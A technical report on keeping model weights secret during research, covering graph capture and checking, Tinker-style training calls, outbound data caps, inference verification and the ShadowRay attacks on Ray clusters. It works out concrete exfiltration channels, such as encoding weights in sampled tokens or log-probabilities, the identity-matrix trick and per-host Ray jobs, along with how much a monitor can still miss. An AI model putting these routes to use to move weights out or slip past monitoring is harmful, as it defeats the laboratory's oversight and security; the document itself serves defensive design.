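The XLA compiler handles the last stage. According to *xla compiler pipeline* (2026), it converts StableHLO into an internal format, plans memory use, and replaces some groups of operations with calls to tuned libraries. It generates code for the rest through LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit. If the model spans many GPUs, XLA also adds the transfers between them, according to a code change by JAX's developers, so the researcher doesn't have to write those.

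The graph contains the weights' names and shapes but not their values. For this network, the graph takes about 1 KB, while the two matrices take 1.07 GB. JAX can save the graph to a file, which another machine can compile and run without the original Python code. The machine that builds the graph doesn't need a GPU, according to Alibaba Cloud's *JAX 中文文档(四)(3)*, a Chinese version of JAX's guide.

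PyTorch's equivalent is torch.export. It runs the model on example inputs and records the operations as a graph, along with any conditions on the inputs, such as a maximum length. PyTorch's *torch.export Programming Model* (2024) explains that the graph works for any inputs that meet the same conditions.

### Where capture fails

Suppose a training script skips a batch when the error is above 10. A dummy tensor has no value to compare with 10, so JAX raises an exception. The researcher has to replace the Python `if` with an operation that puts both branches in the graph and chooses between them when the graph runs. Exported PyTorch graphs have the same restriction. PyTorch's documentation describes them as straight-line code except where the author has used such operations.

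Changing shapes cause trouble too. A graph traced for 1,000 tokens may not accept 1,001, unless the researcher has marked the length as variable.

Side effects are harder to notice because the capture appears to succeed. A `print` statement runs only once, during tracing. If ordinary Python code picks a random number, that number becomes a constant in the graph and every later step reuses it.

Many PyTorch users never encounter these limits because torch.compile, the usual tool for speeding up models, works around them. It compiles the parts of a program it can capture into graphs and leaves the rest to Python, which creates a "graph break" between compiled parts. A respondent in the forum thread *Graph breaks or No graph breaks in torchdynamo* advised having as few graph breaks as possible because they slow the program down. They are a bigger problem at a weight boundary, because the Python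 between two graphs would need real values from the weight process. Either those values would have to leave the process or the Python would have to run inside it. A team that already uses torch.compile may therefore have to rewrite working code.

### Pathways and the IFRT proxy

Google already trains models this way, for other reasons. *Pathways* (Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a researcher's Python program runs as a client and controls thousands of TPUs over a network. The client registers its functions, and servers compile them in the background. When a function runs, its results stay in TPU memory and the client receives a handle, which it can pass to the next function without receiving the data.

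Handles work well for a boundary around the weights. A training step could take a handle to the current weights and return a handle to the new ones, along with the error as an ordinary number.

The network between Python and the TPUs matters only for short computations. When the client made a separate call for each tiny operation, Pathways was much slower than ordinary JAX, mostly because the client waited for each call to enter the queue before sending the next. Pathways matched JAX once each computation was long enough to hide the delay, which took 2.3 milliseconds on 128 TPUs and 35 milliseconds on 2,048. In four training tests, with models of up to 11 billion parameters, the two systems ran at the same speed.

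The example model's 20-second step is more than 500 times as long as 35 milliseconds, so a client that sends one request per step should add almost nothing to the training time, even with four times as many chips. The measurements come from TPUs, which can run longer programs without the host's help than GPUs can, but Barham and colleagues expected most of the design to work on GPUs too.

IFRT, an interface between JAX and the software that drives the chips, allows a similar split. Its proxy forwards JAX's calls over a network, so the Python can run on a different machine from the accelerators. Platanios (2024), in *What is the difference between PJRT, IFRT, and TFRT?*, noticed that JAX's own code wraps IFRT around PJRT, a lower-level interface. Google's *PJRT Plugin to Accelerate Machine Learning* (2024) lists functions for compiling a program, running it, and copying data from the device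 back to the host. Ordinary users need that last function to see their results, but a hostile client could use it to fetch the weights, just as it could use CUDA's copy function.

### NNsight and NDIF

Interpretability researchers can also send experiments to a model on someone else's machines. NNsight is a Python library for reading and changing the numbers inside a model as it runs. NDIF is a research service in the United States that hosts large open-weight models for NNsight's users. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that sets three numbers in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B to 10, which can make the model answer "lie" instead of "truth".

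In the original design, NNsight recorded such an experiment as an "intervention graph". Some of its links read a value from the model's own graph, and others wrote a changed value back. Dummy tensors let the researcher catch mismatched shapes before sending anything. NNsight then sent the graph as JSON, and the server merged it with the model's graph, ran both, and returned only the values the researcher had marked with `.save()`. An NDIF diagram shows the same process for a trillion-parameter model, the size of the example model.

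Running an experiment remotely added roughly the same delay whatever the model's size. For models with 3 billion parameters or more, running remotely was faster than using the researchers' own computing node, and researchers didn't have to wait for the model to load. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared NDIF with Petals, which sends a model's intermediate results to the researcher's computer for editing and then takes them back. NDIF was much faster for these experiments because it kept the data on the server.

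That saving also helps security. At the example model's width, the intermediate results of one layer for 32 prompts of 20 tokens take up 21 MB. If the server instead calculates one 4-byte score per prompt and returns only the scores, it sends out 128 bytes.

However, Google and NDIF did not build these systems to hide weights from a hostile client. In the *Pathways* paper's example, the client prints its results. NDIF gives users "a copy of the parameters", which stops one user's changes from affecting another, but a thief would need only that copy to steal the weights. This does little harm at NDIF, because its users need the model provider's permission and the models are available for download. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues believed companies could adapt the system to secret models, but doing so would require much stricter control over results.

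NNsight has also moved away from graphs. According to the description of its November 2026 release, users can write "ordinary Python" to work with a model's internal values. The developers' guide explains that the library now extracts the user's code and runs it directly on real tensors. An `if` statement can therefore depend on a real value, and `print` statements in a remote experiment run on the server, which returns their output as log messages. This is much more convenient for researchers, but the server has to run their Python.

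Restricting what that Python can do is difficult. Python once included two modules for running untrusted code, but its developers removed them because there were known ways to bypass them, according to the Python Wiki's *Sandboxed Python*. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon also let researchers run arbitrary code inside a model, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues noted that each user therefore needed a separate copy. The older graph design is the better starting point for protected weights.

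### What the weight process has to check

A graph is safer than Python only if its operations are harmless. In TensorFlow, an older Google framework, a graph can read and write files, use the network and start other programs with the permissions of the TensorFlow process, according to an earlier version of the framework's security policy. Under the current policy, which CERT/CC quotes, running an untrusted graph is "equivalent to running untrusted code".

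The weight process should therefore start from a list of permitted operations and reject everything else.

| Check | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Only operations on an approved list | Access to files, the network or other programs |
| No host callbacks | Calls to Python or other host code in the middle of a graph |
| No custom kernels without review | GPU code that reads outside its tensors |
| Limits on graph size, memory and loops | Jobs that exhaust the machine or never finish |
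| Limits on the number and size of outputs | Bulk copying of the weights |

A list of approved operations has to exclude dangerous standard operations as well as unfamiliar ones. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TF 300* describes a scanner that flags TensorFlow models with operators outside the standard set, but *My model is malware to you* (2025) presented an attack that hides malicious behavior in a model using little-known capabilities of TensorFlow's own functions.

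StableHLO is a better basis because most of its operations are plain arithmetic or move data within a tensor. The main exception is `custom_call`, which runs a function from outside the graph. JAX uses it for hand-written kernels and for many host callbacks, such as the one that prints a value during a run. The weight process should reject every `custom_call` that doesn't name a reviewed kernel, as well as the operations that send data to the host or receive data from it. Checking the graph isn't enough if the client uses IFRT, because the IFRT message types listed on pkg.go.dev include a separate one for host callbacks.

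Limits on graph size can be tight. If the example model had 100 layers of 50 operations each, at 200 bytes per operation, its graph would take 1 MB. The receiver can also estimate the work before running a graph, since JAX can estimate the number of arithmetic operations in a compiled program. For the two-layer network this should be about 1.07 billion per token. Loops need a fixed maximum number of repetitions, or a graph could occupy the GPUs until someone stopped it.

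### Where the compiler runs

The compiler reads a graph that an attacker may have written, and its output runs next to the weights. If the compiler runs inside the weight process, a bug in how it handles an unusual graph could give the attacker control of that process. XLA and LLVM are both very large, so including them would undo much of the work of shrinking the trusted code base.

Running the compiler on the researcher's side avoids that problem, but the weight process would then receive machine code and would need a GPU kernel validator to check what the code could read.

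A better arrangement is to run the compiler in its own microVM on the trusted side, with no weights, no keys and no network connection except to the weight process. The compiler can work without the weights because it needs only the tensors' shapes. It may need a GPU to time different versions of a kernel, but it can run those tests on random numbers. Starting a new microVM for each graph prevents a malicious graph from tampering with the next researcher's code.

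However, the microVM protects only the compiler's surroundings. An attacker who takes over the compiler still controls the code it produces, and that code can read every weight in the process. A small program in front of the compiler could help by parsing each graph, checking it and writing a clean copy, so that the compiler never reads the attacker's original file. This would block attacks on the compiler's parser, but not a valid graph that triggers a bug during optimization.

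A smaller compiler would also help. *Learning MLIR and HLO by Building a Tiny StableHLO-to-LLVM IR Compiler* (2026) describes a prototype that one developer built with coding agents. The prototype still depends on LLVM and stops before producing machine code.

The most cautious option is to have no compiler. The weight process would go through the graph and call a reviewed kernel for each operation. Large matrix multiplications would run at nearly full speed, since they already use tuned kernels. Sequences of small operations would run more slowly, because three element-by-element operations in a row would read and write the whole tensor three times, while a compiled kernel could do it once. That slowdown may be acceptable for short experiments, and the laboratory could compile and review the graph later if an experiment is worth running for longer.

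### A graph that returns the weights

A valid graph can still send out a whole weight matrix. For example, a graph could have one input, the matrix `w1`, and one operation, which returns `w1`. This graph is well-formed, has correct types and uses no forbidden operations. r-xla, a project that brings StableHLO to the R programming language, uses type rules to reject invalid programs as the user builds them, but such rules would accept this graph.

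The weight process needs information-flow rules, which track where data comes from. It marks the weights as secret, along with the result of any operation that uses secret data. Secret tensors can stay inside the process as new weights or as handles, but they can't leave. These rules block the return of `w1` and anything computed from it, such as `w1` plus zero. A rule against returning an input directly would not help much, because the attacker could add zero to the matrix first.

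They also block every result a researcher wants. An exact rule would allow a result to leave only if changing the weights could never change it, but the training error and every answer the model gives depend on the weights.

A practical system therefore has to let some data derived from the weights leave the weight process. The laboratory could release only the outputs of a few fixed operations within that process, such as averaging the error over a batch or picking the next token. This suits work on a new optimizer, which has to return little besides the error, and a new architecture needs little more.

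Even so, an attacker who writes the graph can choose what goes into those fixed operations. The graph could ignore the prompt and set the scores so that the next token encodes part of a weight. With 128,000 possible tokens, each token can carry 17 bits. At 10,000 tokens per second, stealing the example model's 2 TB would take about three years. If the interface also returned the hundred highest scores, the graph could hide roughly 350 bytes in the output for each token, which would shorten the theft to about a week.

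Working out the weights from a fixed model's answers is much harder than extracting them with a graph the attacker has written. A limit that is safe for an inference server may therefore be far too loose for a server that accepts graphs. The laboratory should count all the graphs that one person sends against a single limit, or an attacker could steal the weights bit by bit through many small experiments.

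Interpretability is the hardest case because researchers need to both set and read internal values, so an approved list would have to allow both. NNsight's "truth" example changes three inputs to a weight matrix. An attacker could use the same ability for the identity-matrix trick, setting the input at each token to a different row of the identity matrix. With a prompt of 16,384 tokens, the attacker could extract a whole matrix of the example model.

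The weight process could withhold raw values from any layer whose input the researcher has changed, and return only scores calculated on the server. That would still allow experiments that measure how a change affects the model's final answer. But it would rule out much exploratory work, in which the researcher doesn't yet know which score to ask for.

Human or automated reviewers can catch some of the remaining attacks. A graph lists every operation it will perform, whereas Python can build its instructions while it runs, so reviewers are more likely to notice when a graph sends a weight matrix to an output. A careful attacker can still hide the leak by spreading it over many ordinary-looking operations.

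### Compile time and debugging

A large model takes time to compile and must be recompiled after every change to the graph. If compiling took two minutes and all 8,192 GPUs in the example model's run sat idle, each change would waste 273 GPU-hours. Compiling in the background, as Pathways does, lets the GPUs work on something else, though the researcher still has to wait. Teams that use JAX already accept most of this delay. The boundary adds time for the checks and, for unusual graphs, for human review.

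Changes in shape can also force a new compilation. Researchers commonly avoid this by padding text to a few standard lengths, but padding 1,100 tokens to 2,048 wastes 46% of the space. Compilers can instead produce code that accepts varying lengths, but the respondent in the PyTorch forum thread warned that compilation speeds up such code less.

Sending compiled graphs hurts debugging more than speed. When the error suddenly rises, a researcher would normally stop the program and look at the tensors, but doing so across a weight boundary would mean requesting secret data. The weight process can instead report a few fixed statistics for each layer, such as the average, the largest value and the number of invalid values. For 100 layers, these three statistics take 1.2 KB per step at 4 bytes each, which must count toward the output limit.

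The graph contains no weights, so the researcher can run the same operations outside the boundary on a smaller version of the model with random weights, using any debugging tool. This should expose wrong shapes, missing operations and most mathematical mistakes. Problems that appear only with the real weights, such as numbers that grow too large in one layer late in training, will take much longer to find.

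## Running the training loop outside the weight boundary

Most of a training loop only issues instructions to the code that does the arithmetic. The loop can therefore run as ordinary Python on a machine with no GPU, as long as the process that holds the weights provides commands for the arithmetic. Much research changes only the loop's instructions, for example by choosing different data, rewards or loss functions.

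Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, has sold a service like this since October 2025. According to the company's *Tinker*, the customer writes the training loop and the company's GPUs hold the model, which can have more than 1 trillion weights, like the example model. Most of the models are public and customers can download the versions they train, so the service was not meant to keep weights secret. It is still a good test of how much research can be done through a few calls.

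Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes Tinker as "the same post-training API frontier labs use internally". Post-training is the work done on a model after its first long run on general text. The company doesn't name any laboratories or mention whether any of them use such an interface to protect weights. Post-training now accounts for a large part of the computing power used in training. Lambert's *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026) estimated that reinforcement learning on balance uses more computing power than the first run.

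### One training step through Tinker

Suppose a researcher wants to improve a model's mathematics with reinforcement learning. The training loop sends problems, as token numbers, to the `sample` call. The service generates answers and returns their tokens, each with its log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave that token. The loop then grades the answers and gives each token an "advantage", which is positive if training should make the token more likely and negative if training should make it less likely.

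Next, the loop calls `forward_backward`. Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss Functions* lists what it sends for each position: the input token, the target token that should follow, the target's log-probability at sampling, and its advantage. The service runs the model forward to get each target's current log-probability and calculates the loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

loss = −Σ exp(current log-probability − log-probability at sampling) × advantage

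The exponential corrects for small differences between the model that generated the answers and the model being trained. The service then runs backward through the layers to calculate the gradients.

Thinking Machines Lab's *TrainingClient*, the reference for the customer-side software, documents the remaining calls. `optim_step` applies the gradients to the weights, using settings such as the learning rate, and `save_state` stores a checkpoint and returns its location. A separate call makes the new weights available for sampling.

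| Call | What enters | What leaves | Change needed for secret weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sample` | Prompt, sampling settings | Answers, log-probabilities | Limit total output |
| `forward_backward` | Tokens, numbers for the loss | Log-probabilities, loss | Return only the loss where possible |
| `optim_step` | Optimizer settings | Confirmation | Restrict settings to fixed ranges |
| `save_state` | A name | The checkpoint's location | Store it where the loop can't read it |

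The reference lists gradients among the results of `forward_backward`, although the page on loss functions lists only log-probabilities and a total loss. A weight process should keep gradients inside the process, because a full set is as large as the model. It should also remove the call that exports trained weights.

Each call immediately returns a placeholder for its result, and the service carries out requests in order, so the loop can submit the optimizer step before the gradients are ready. This hides most of the network delay.

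### What a custom loss function costs

The built-in losses cover the most common methods. For other methods, the researcher can write the loss as a Python function. Thinking Machines Lab's *Custom Loss Functions* explains that this function stays on the researcher's machine, so the service never has to run or unpickle the researcher's code.

The service first runs the model forward and returns a log-probability for each target token. The researcher's machine puts these into the function and uses PyTorch to work out a slope for each one, meaning how fast the loss changes as that log-probability changes. It sends the slopes back. The service then runs a forward and a backward pass on a much simpler loss:

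substitute loss = Σ (log-probability × slope)

The slopes are treated as constants, so by the chain rule the service's loss has the same gradient as the researcher's function. For example, if the researcher's loss is the sum of the squared log-probabilities, and two tokens have log-probabilities of −1 and −3, the loss is 10 and the slopes are −2 and −6. The service then minimizes −2 times the first log-probability minus 6 times the second. This pushes both log-probabilities toward zero, the second three times as hard as the first, just as the original loss would.

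Thinking Machines Lab says a custom loss takes 1.5 times as much arithmetic as a built-in one, and up to three times as long to run because of how the service schedules its work. The 1.5 figure makes sense for LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the method Tinker uses, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices beside them. Under LoRA, the forward and backward passes need similar amounts of arithmetic, so a second forward pass increases the total by half. If training updates every weight, the backward pass needs about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the extra forward pass adds only about a third. The example model's 20-second step would then take about 27 seconds, assuming no scheduling delays.

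Network transfer accounts for almost none of that time. The tokens, log-probabilities and slopes for one step total 192 MB, which a 50 GB per second link transfers in about 4 milliseconds. A weight process could also avoid the second forward pass by keeping the first one's intermediate results in GPU memory until the slopes arrive. This would work if the loss treats small groups of examples separately, but a loss that compares examples across the whole batch would need too much memory.

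A newer option in Tinker lets the service run certain custom losses in a single pass. This removes the extra work but moves the loss function to the trusted side. A weight process that offered this would have to accept the function as a computation graph and check it before running it.

### Research that the calls cannot express

A custom loss can use any data the researcher has, but the only data it receives from the model is the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens. This is enough for direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A loss that penalizes activity in a particular layer can't be computed this way, because it needs that layer's activations.

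Some losses need the probabilities of tokens the model didn't choose. Tinker allows several target tokens at each position, and its documentation gives the example of comparing the four answer letters in a multiple-choice question. With 100 candidates per position, the example model's traffic would grow a hundredfold to 19.2 GB per step, which would take only 0.4 seconds to send at 50 GB per second. Sending probabilities for the whole vocabulary would take over a thousand times as long.

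Customers can't develop new optimizers through Tinker's calls, because the gradients never reach them. Thinking Machines Lab's *What's new* announced Dimuon, an optimizer that reached a lower loss in fewer steps than the standard one in the company's supervised tests. Customers can select Dimuon and adjust its settings, but they couldn't have developed it through Tinker. They can't develop new architectures either, because they pick a model by name.

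The design also works for training all of a model's weights, although Tinker supports only LoRA. Together AI's *API Reference* describes a training server that can do both with nearly the same calls. Other companies have adopted the interface too. Fireworks AI's *custom train step* runs Tinker's own software and the loss function on the customer's side. Baseten offers the same main calls, plus one that downloads a checkpoint. AgentScope publishes TuFT, a server that people can install on their own machines and control with Tinker's software. A laboratory could therefore try the design on a public model without writing a new interface, and its researchers may already know the calls.

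### What fits into a 20-second step

Suppose a single 50 GB/s link connects the research machines to the cluster that holds the example model. The table shows how long different kinds of data, each sent once per step, would take to cross that link.

| Data for all 16 million tokens | Size | Transfer time | Research that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token numbers | 64 MB | 1.3 ms | Choice and order of training data |
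| One log-probability per token | 64 MB | 1.3 ms | Custom losses, reinforcement learning |
| 100 log-probabilities per token | 6.4 GB | 0.13 s | Learning from another model's top choices |
| One layer's activations | 524 GB | 10 s | Losses that use internal values |
| Scores for the whole vocabulary | 4.1 TB | 82 s | Learning from another model's full predictions |
| All the weights | 2 TB | 40 s | An optimizer that runs outside |

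Work on data, rewards, custom losses and training schedules is easy to do outside the weight boundary, and so is reinforcement learning with long answers. Lambert cites Beam, a model that attempted tasks more than 100 million times in four weeks, or about 41 times per second. If each attempt were 20,000 tokens long, the model would produce 3.3 MB per second.

Activations, the numbers that pass between layers, are the borderline case. They could be sent out during a 20-second step if the transfer overlapped with the next calculation. A loss that uses them also has to send gradients back, which brings the total transfer time to 21 seconds, longer than the step. Studying one token in a thousand would require transferring only 524 MB. Sending out full predictions would take longer than the step, and so would running the optimizer outside. The optimizer would also have to send the new weights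 back, for a total of 80 seconds, and it would put a copy of the model on the researcher's side.

More links would solve the speed problem. If each of the 1,024 hosts had its own 50 GB/s connection to the research machines, one layer's activations would cross in 10 milliseconds, but the same links could carry out all the weights in 40 milliseconds. Even the single link could carry them out in 40 seconds, so a boundary needs an outbound limit far below its network's capacity.

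### Chiron and CITADEL++

Research code that needs too much data from the weight process has to run beside the weights. Two earlier systems let untrusted training code run beside a secret, but the secret was the training data rather than the weights.

*Chiron* (Hunt, Song and colleagues, 2018) addresses the case where a customer, such as a hospital, wants an AI company to train a model on private records but can't inspect the company's code because the company won't reveal its methods. Chiron runs the training inside an enclave built on Intel's SGX technology. The enclave keeps the machine's owner out, but it doesn't stop the company's code from sending the records away, so Chiron also puts that code in a sandbox called Ryoan.

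The company's code defines the model's structure, the loss, the optimizer and any changes to the input data. Generic software, including the Theano framework and a C compiler, then repeats the training steps. This software runs inside the enclave but outside the sandbox, and the company's code can reach it only through an interface that the sandbox controls. The customer has to trust the sandbox and the public tools, but not the company's design.

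Chiron can let untrusted code read secret training data because the code's author gets nothing back. Hunt and colleagues recognized that a maliciously designed model could reveal its training data in its answers, so they let only the customer query the finished model. A researcher at an AI laboratory, however, has to see results, so sandboxing the code solves only part of the problem.

*Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024) describes CITADEL++, which divides the training code in two. One part reads the private data and calculates gradients, and the other combines the gradients and updates the model. The first part runs inside a confidential virtual machine, in a sandbox with no network and its own file system. Its results can leave only through what the researchers call a privacy barrier.

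The barrier uses differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a result. It caps the size of the gradients and adds random noise, so the output reveals little about any individual even if the code was written to leak data. For a transformer, the sandbox and its integrity checks slowed training by 3.6%.

A similar sandbox could confine a researcher's optimizer beside the weights, although the laboratory would still have to control any GPU kernels the optimizer used. The privacy barrier is much harder to adapt because it relies on each person's records making only a small difference to the average. Every useful result depends heavily on the weights, so noise strong enough to hide them would also hide what the researcher wanted to measure.

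### Working out weights from honest answers

An attacker who controls only the research side has to work out the weights from the results the weight process returns, because that process still follows its rules. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this for one layer of commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

A language model's last layer multiplies the numbers representing the current position by a weight matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the example model, it turns 16,384 numbers into 128,000 scores. The scores can therefore vary in only 16,384 independent ways. An attacker who collects a few more than 16,384 full sets of scores will find that the later sets are combinations of earlier ones. The number of sets collected before this happens is the layer's width. The attacker can then use standard linear algebra to recover the matrix,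 except for an unknown transformation that mixes its columns.

The companies' interfaces did not return full sets of scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it let users raise the score of any token. Carlini and colleagues used that setting to bring each token in turn into the group whose log-probabilities were returned. They extracted the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost less than $2,000.

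OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. Carlini and colleagues discussed defenses such as letting users block tokens but not adjust their scores, adding noise to the results, and adding extra dimensions to the last layer to disguise its width. The attack doesn't extend to the layers below, because the operations between them are nonlinear.

Tinker's calls would make the attack easier, since the caller can request the log-probability of any target token. Recovering the example model's last layer would take about 2.1 billion log-probabilities. At 16 million per step, that is 131 steps, or 44 minutes of normal traffic. The layer is about 4.2 GB, or 0.2% of the model. Training calls may reveal more, because the attacker can train on a chosen example and measure how the log-probabilities change. Those changes depend on gradients from every layer. A weight process should limit how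 many log-probabilities each researcher receives over a whole project, and it should refuse long series of requests repeating the same text with different targets.

An attacker can also use the answers to train a copy of the model. This doesn't recover the weights, but it can reproduce some of the model's abilities from much less data than the weights take up. Ten billion tokens of answers are 40 GB, or 2% of the size of the example model's weights. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets that the SL5 draft protects.

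### If the weight process is compromised too

An attacker who also controls the weight process can read the weights directly and only has to get them out, which the permitted calls make possible. For example, the process could return four bytes of the weights in place of each log-probability, and a partner on the research side could collect them. The messages would still have the right size and format.

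At one 4-byte log-probability per token, the channel carries 64 MB per step, or 3.2 MB per second, so an attacker could steal 2 TB in about a week. Rounding each log-probability to one byte would extend that to 29 days. Training doesn't necessarily corrupt the copy by changing the weights during the theft, because the attacker can save a snapshot first, and with LoRA the original weights never change.

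Supervised training, in which the model learns from examples with known answers, doesn't need the channel, because the loop needs only the average loss. Reinforcement learning is harder to restrict because, if the graders are outside the weight boundary, the model's answers have to cross it. Even at 17 bits per token, the answers in each step come to 34 MB, and an attacker could use them to send out all the model's weights in two weeks.

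The SL5 draft's physical cap on data leaving a Weight Enclave is meant for this case. Hardware enforces it, so an attacker who controls all the software still can't raise the rate. The laboratory sets the limit according to the size of its model and how long it wants a theft to take. Transfers too large for this limit have to leave on encrypted physical media. Anthropic had already adopted a related control, early limits on outbound traffic from the systems that hold its weights, which it announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

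To make stealing the example model take at least five years, a laboratory would limit outbound traffic to about 12.7 KB per second, or 250 KB per step. That is plenty for loss values and routine statistics, but only enough for the text of fewer than 1% of the tokens in each step. The limit doesn't apply to inbound traffic, so the loop can still send in any amount of data.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to stay under the limit, such as combining results inside the enclave and removing the model's reasoning from its answers. If reasoning made up 95% of the tokens, removing it would reduce the answers to 1.7 MB per step and lengthen the time needed to steal the weights from two weeks to nine months. That is still nearly seven times as much data per step as the five-year limit allows.

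The loop can train on the model's reasoning without receiving it. The weight process could keep each full answer, release only the final part with an ID, and later accept that ID with a reward. Tinker does something similar for one training method. Its service records extra information during sampling, and later training requests refer to that information by number.

Grading some answers inside the enclave would help too. A small program that compares a number with the correct answer could pass the draft's review and run there. Coding tasks are harder to grade there because grading them means running programs the model wrote. The enclave accepts only approved code, so those programs have to leave it and count toward the limit. A laboratory following the draft would have to allow a faster rate, use fewer coding tasks, or accept slower training.

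### Checking outputs for hidden data

Another way to slow an attacker is to check whether the model would have given the answers the server sends out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes this. Language models usually choose among likely tokens at random, and a compromised server can hide data in those choices without making the text look strange. But computers generate these random choices from a starting number called a seed. If a trusted machine knows the seed, it can run the same prompt through the same model and work out which token the server should have chosen.

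The two machines won't always agree, because GPUs round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the work. When the choice is close, the check must therefore accept a few alternatives, and an attacker can still hide some data in the choice among them. On a 30-billion-parameter model, Rinberg and colleagues reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of what was possible without the check, while wrongly flagging 0.01% of honest results. That would slow a theft more than 200-fold. If the result held for the example model, the two-week theft through full answers would take more than seven years.

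The checking machine needs its own copy of the weights, so it belongs inside the weight boundary. It should share as little software as possible with the server it checks. Checking an answer is faster than generating it because the machine can process all its tokens at once, but checking every answer in a large training run would still take a lot of compute. A laboratory could instead check a random sample of answers and stop the run if too many tokens were wrong.

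The same machine could recalculate log-probabilities and round off the digits that vary between honest runs, which would leave an attacker fewer places to hide data. Unusual sampling methods are harder to check because the checker has to reproduce each one exactly. Thiergart and colleagues also call for monitoring to detect hidden data, but they rely on the physical limit if monitoring fails.

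## The privileges of Ray, Kubernetes and other job orchestrators

Limiting what a training loop can request does little to protect the weights if an attacker can start another program on the machines that hold them. Job orchestrators such as Ray, Kubernetes and Slurm are designed to start programs on other machines, so anyone who controls the orchestrator can usually run code on the machines that hold the weights.

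### From a job request to a running program

To run an evaluation on eight GPUs, a researcher sends the orchestrator a job description, which lists the container image, the command to run, the number of GPUs, the storage to attach and any secrets the program needs, such as a database password. The orchestrator's scheduler picks a host with eight free GPUs. The orchestrator keeps an agent running on every host, and the agent on the chosen host downloads the image, attaches the storage, supplies the secrets, starts the program and collects its logs.

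| What the orchestrator can do | How an attacker could use it |
|---|---|
| Start any program on any host | Run a program that reads the weight process's memory |
| Choose the image | Replace the weight process with a version that also sends the weights elsewhere |
| Attach storage | Give a research job access to the checkpoints |
| Pass secrets | Give the attacker's program a decryption key |
| Read logs and open a shell in a running job | Collect data from inside the weight process |

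A sandbox around each job doesn't protect the host from an attacker who controls the orchestrator, because the orchestrator decides whether to use the sandbox. In Kubernetes, one field in the job description selects a sandbox such as gVisor or Kata. The attacker can leave the field out and start the job as root with access to the host's files.

### Ray's trust in its network

Ray is an open-source system, maintained by the company Anyscale, for running Python on many machines. Reinforcement-learning frameworks such as verl and OpenRLHF use it to start both the training processes and the inference servers, so it often controls every process that holds the weights.

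Ray pickles Python functions that a researcher has marked as remote, sends them to other machines and runs them there. Its Jobs API also accepts commands such as `python train.py` in web requests. Ray's security guide tells operators to run only trusted code on an isolated network, because Ray doesn't distinguish experiments from attacks. Ray also doesn't isolate jobs in the same cluster from one another or control what each developer may do there, so teams that need isolation have to run separate clusters.

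This rules out a boundary around the weights inside a single Ray cluster. If the process holding the decrypted weights shares a cluster with a researcher's data filter, the filter can use Ray to run a function on that process's host. Ray normally runs the function and the process under the same Linux account, so the function may be able to read the weights.

### The ShadowRay attacks

In late 2023, security researchers reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four of them in version 2.8.1. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was that the Jobs API didn't check who was sending a job, so anyone who could reach Ray's web dashboard could run commands on the cluster.

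Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* revealed in March 2024 that attackers were already doing this. Oligo named the campaign ShadowRay and traced signs of it back to September 2023, before the flaw was public. Most of the clusters it identified were running cryptocurrency miners or reverse shells, which give an attacker a command line on the machine. The attackers had also copied password hashes with a one-line job that printed the system's password file.

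Oligo found many other secrets that the attackers could reach, including private login keys, database passwords and access tokens for OpenAI and Hugging Face. Many clusters ran as root, and some had access to the Kubernetes system that managed them. An attacker could have stolen or altered models, but Oligo didn't confirm that either happened.

A different group used the same flaw in 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) explains that these attackers had Ray list every working machine in a cluster and then submitted one job to each. Ray's scheduler sent the jobs to the machines, so the attackers didn't need a second flaw to spread. On the example model's cluster, 1,024 such jobs could each copy a 2 GB share of the weights, so splitting the model across many hosts would give no protection.

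The attackers also read the error messages in Ray's job logs to correct their own code, which a language model had probably written. They limited some jobs to 60% of a cluster's processors to avoid attention. On one cluster of Nvidia A100 GPUs, a hidden miner was using 23.9 GB of GPU memory while the dashboard showed no GPU activity. Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo found proprietary model files on some of the compromised machines. One server had a 240 GB archive of source code, models and datasets on attached network storage. The two researchers confirmed that the attackers took database passwords, but described the theft of models only as possible.

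GitLab removed the attackers' account on November 5, 2025, and they moved to GitHub within days. When GitHub blocked them on November 17, they opened a new account in under two hours.

### How many clusters were exposed

Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 affected hosts in March 2024, while Oligo reported thousands of servers that month. The figures may be compatible, because Oligo also reported hundreds of clusters with many machines in each, and one exposed dashboard gives access to a whole cluster.

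For November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz reported more than 230,000 exposed servers in one place and over 200,000 in another. They called this a tenfold increase, although growth from a few thousand would be much more than tenfold. Some of the servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and only a portion were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on the number of real targets at that time. Oligo sells protection against such attacks, but the attacks are well documented, and MITRE's *ShadowRay* lists the first campaign in a public catalog of known attacks.

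### Whether missing authentication was a flaw

Anyscale disputed CVE-2023-48022 because running submitted code is Ray's purpose. Security Boulevard's *Hundreds of Clusters Attacked Due to Unpatched Flaw in Ray AI Framework* (2024) quotes the company's statement that "Ray’s security boundary is outside of the Ray cluster", so operators had to keep untrusted machines away from the cluster. Anyscale planned to add authentication later, but considered the change complicated and likely to break existing programs.

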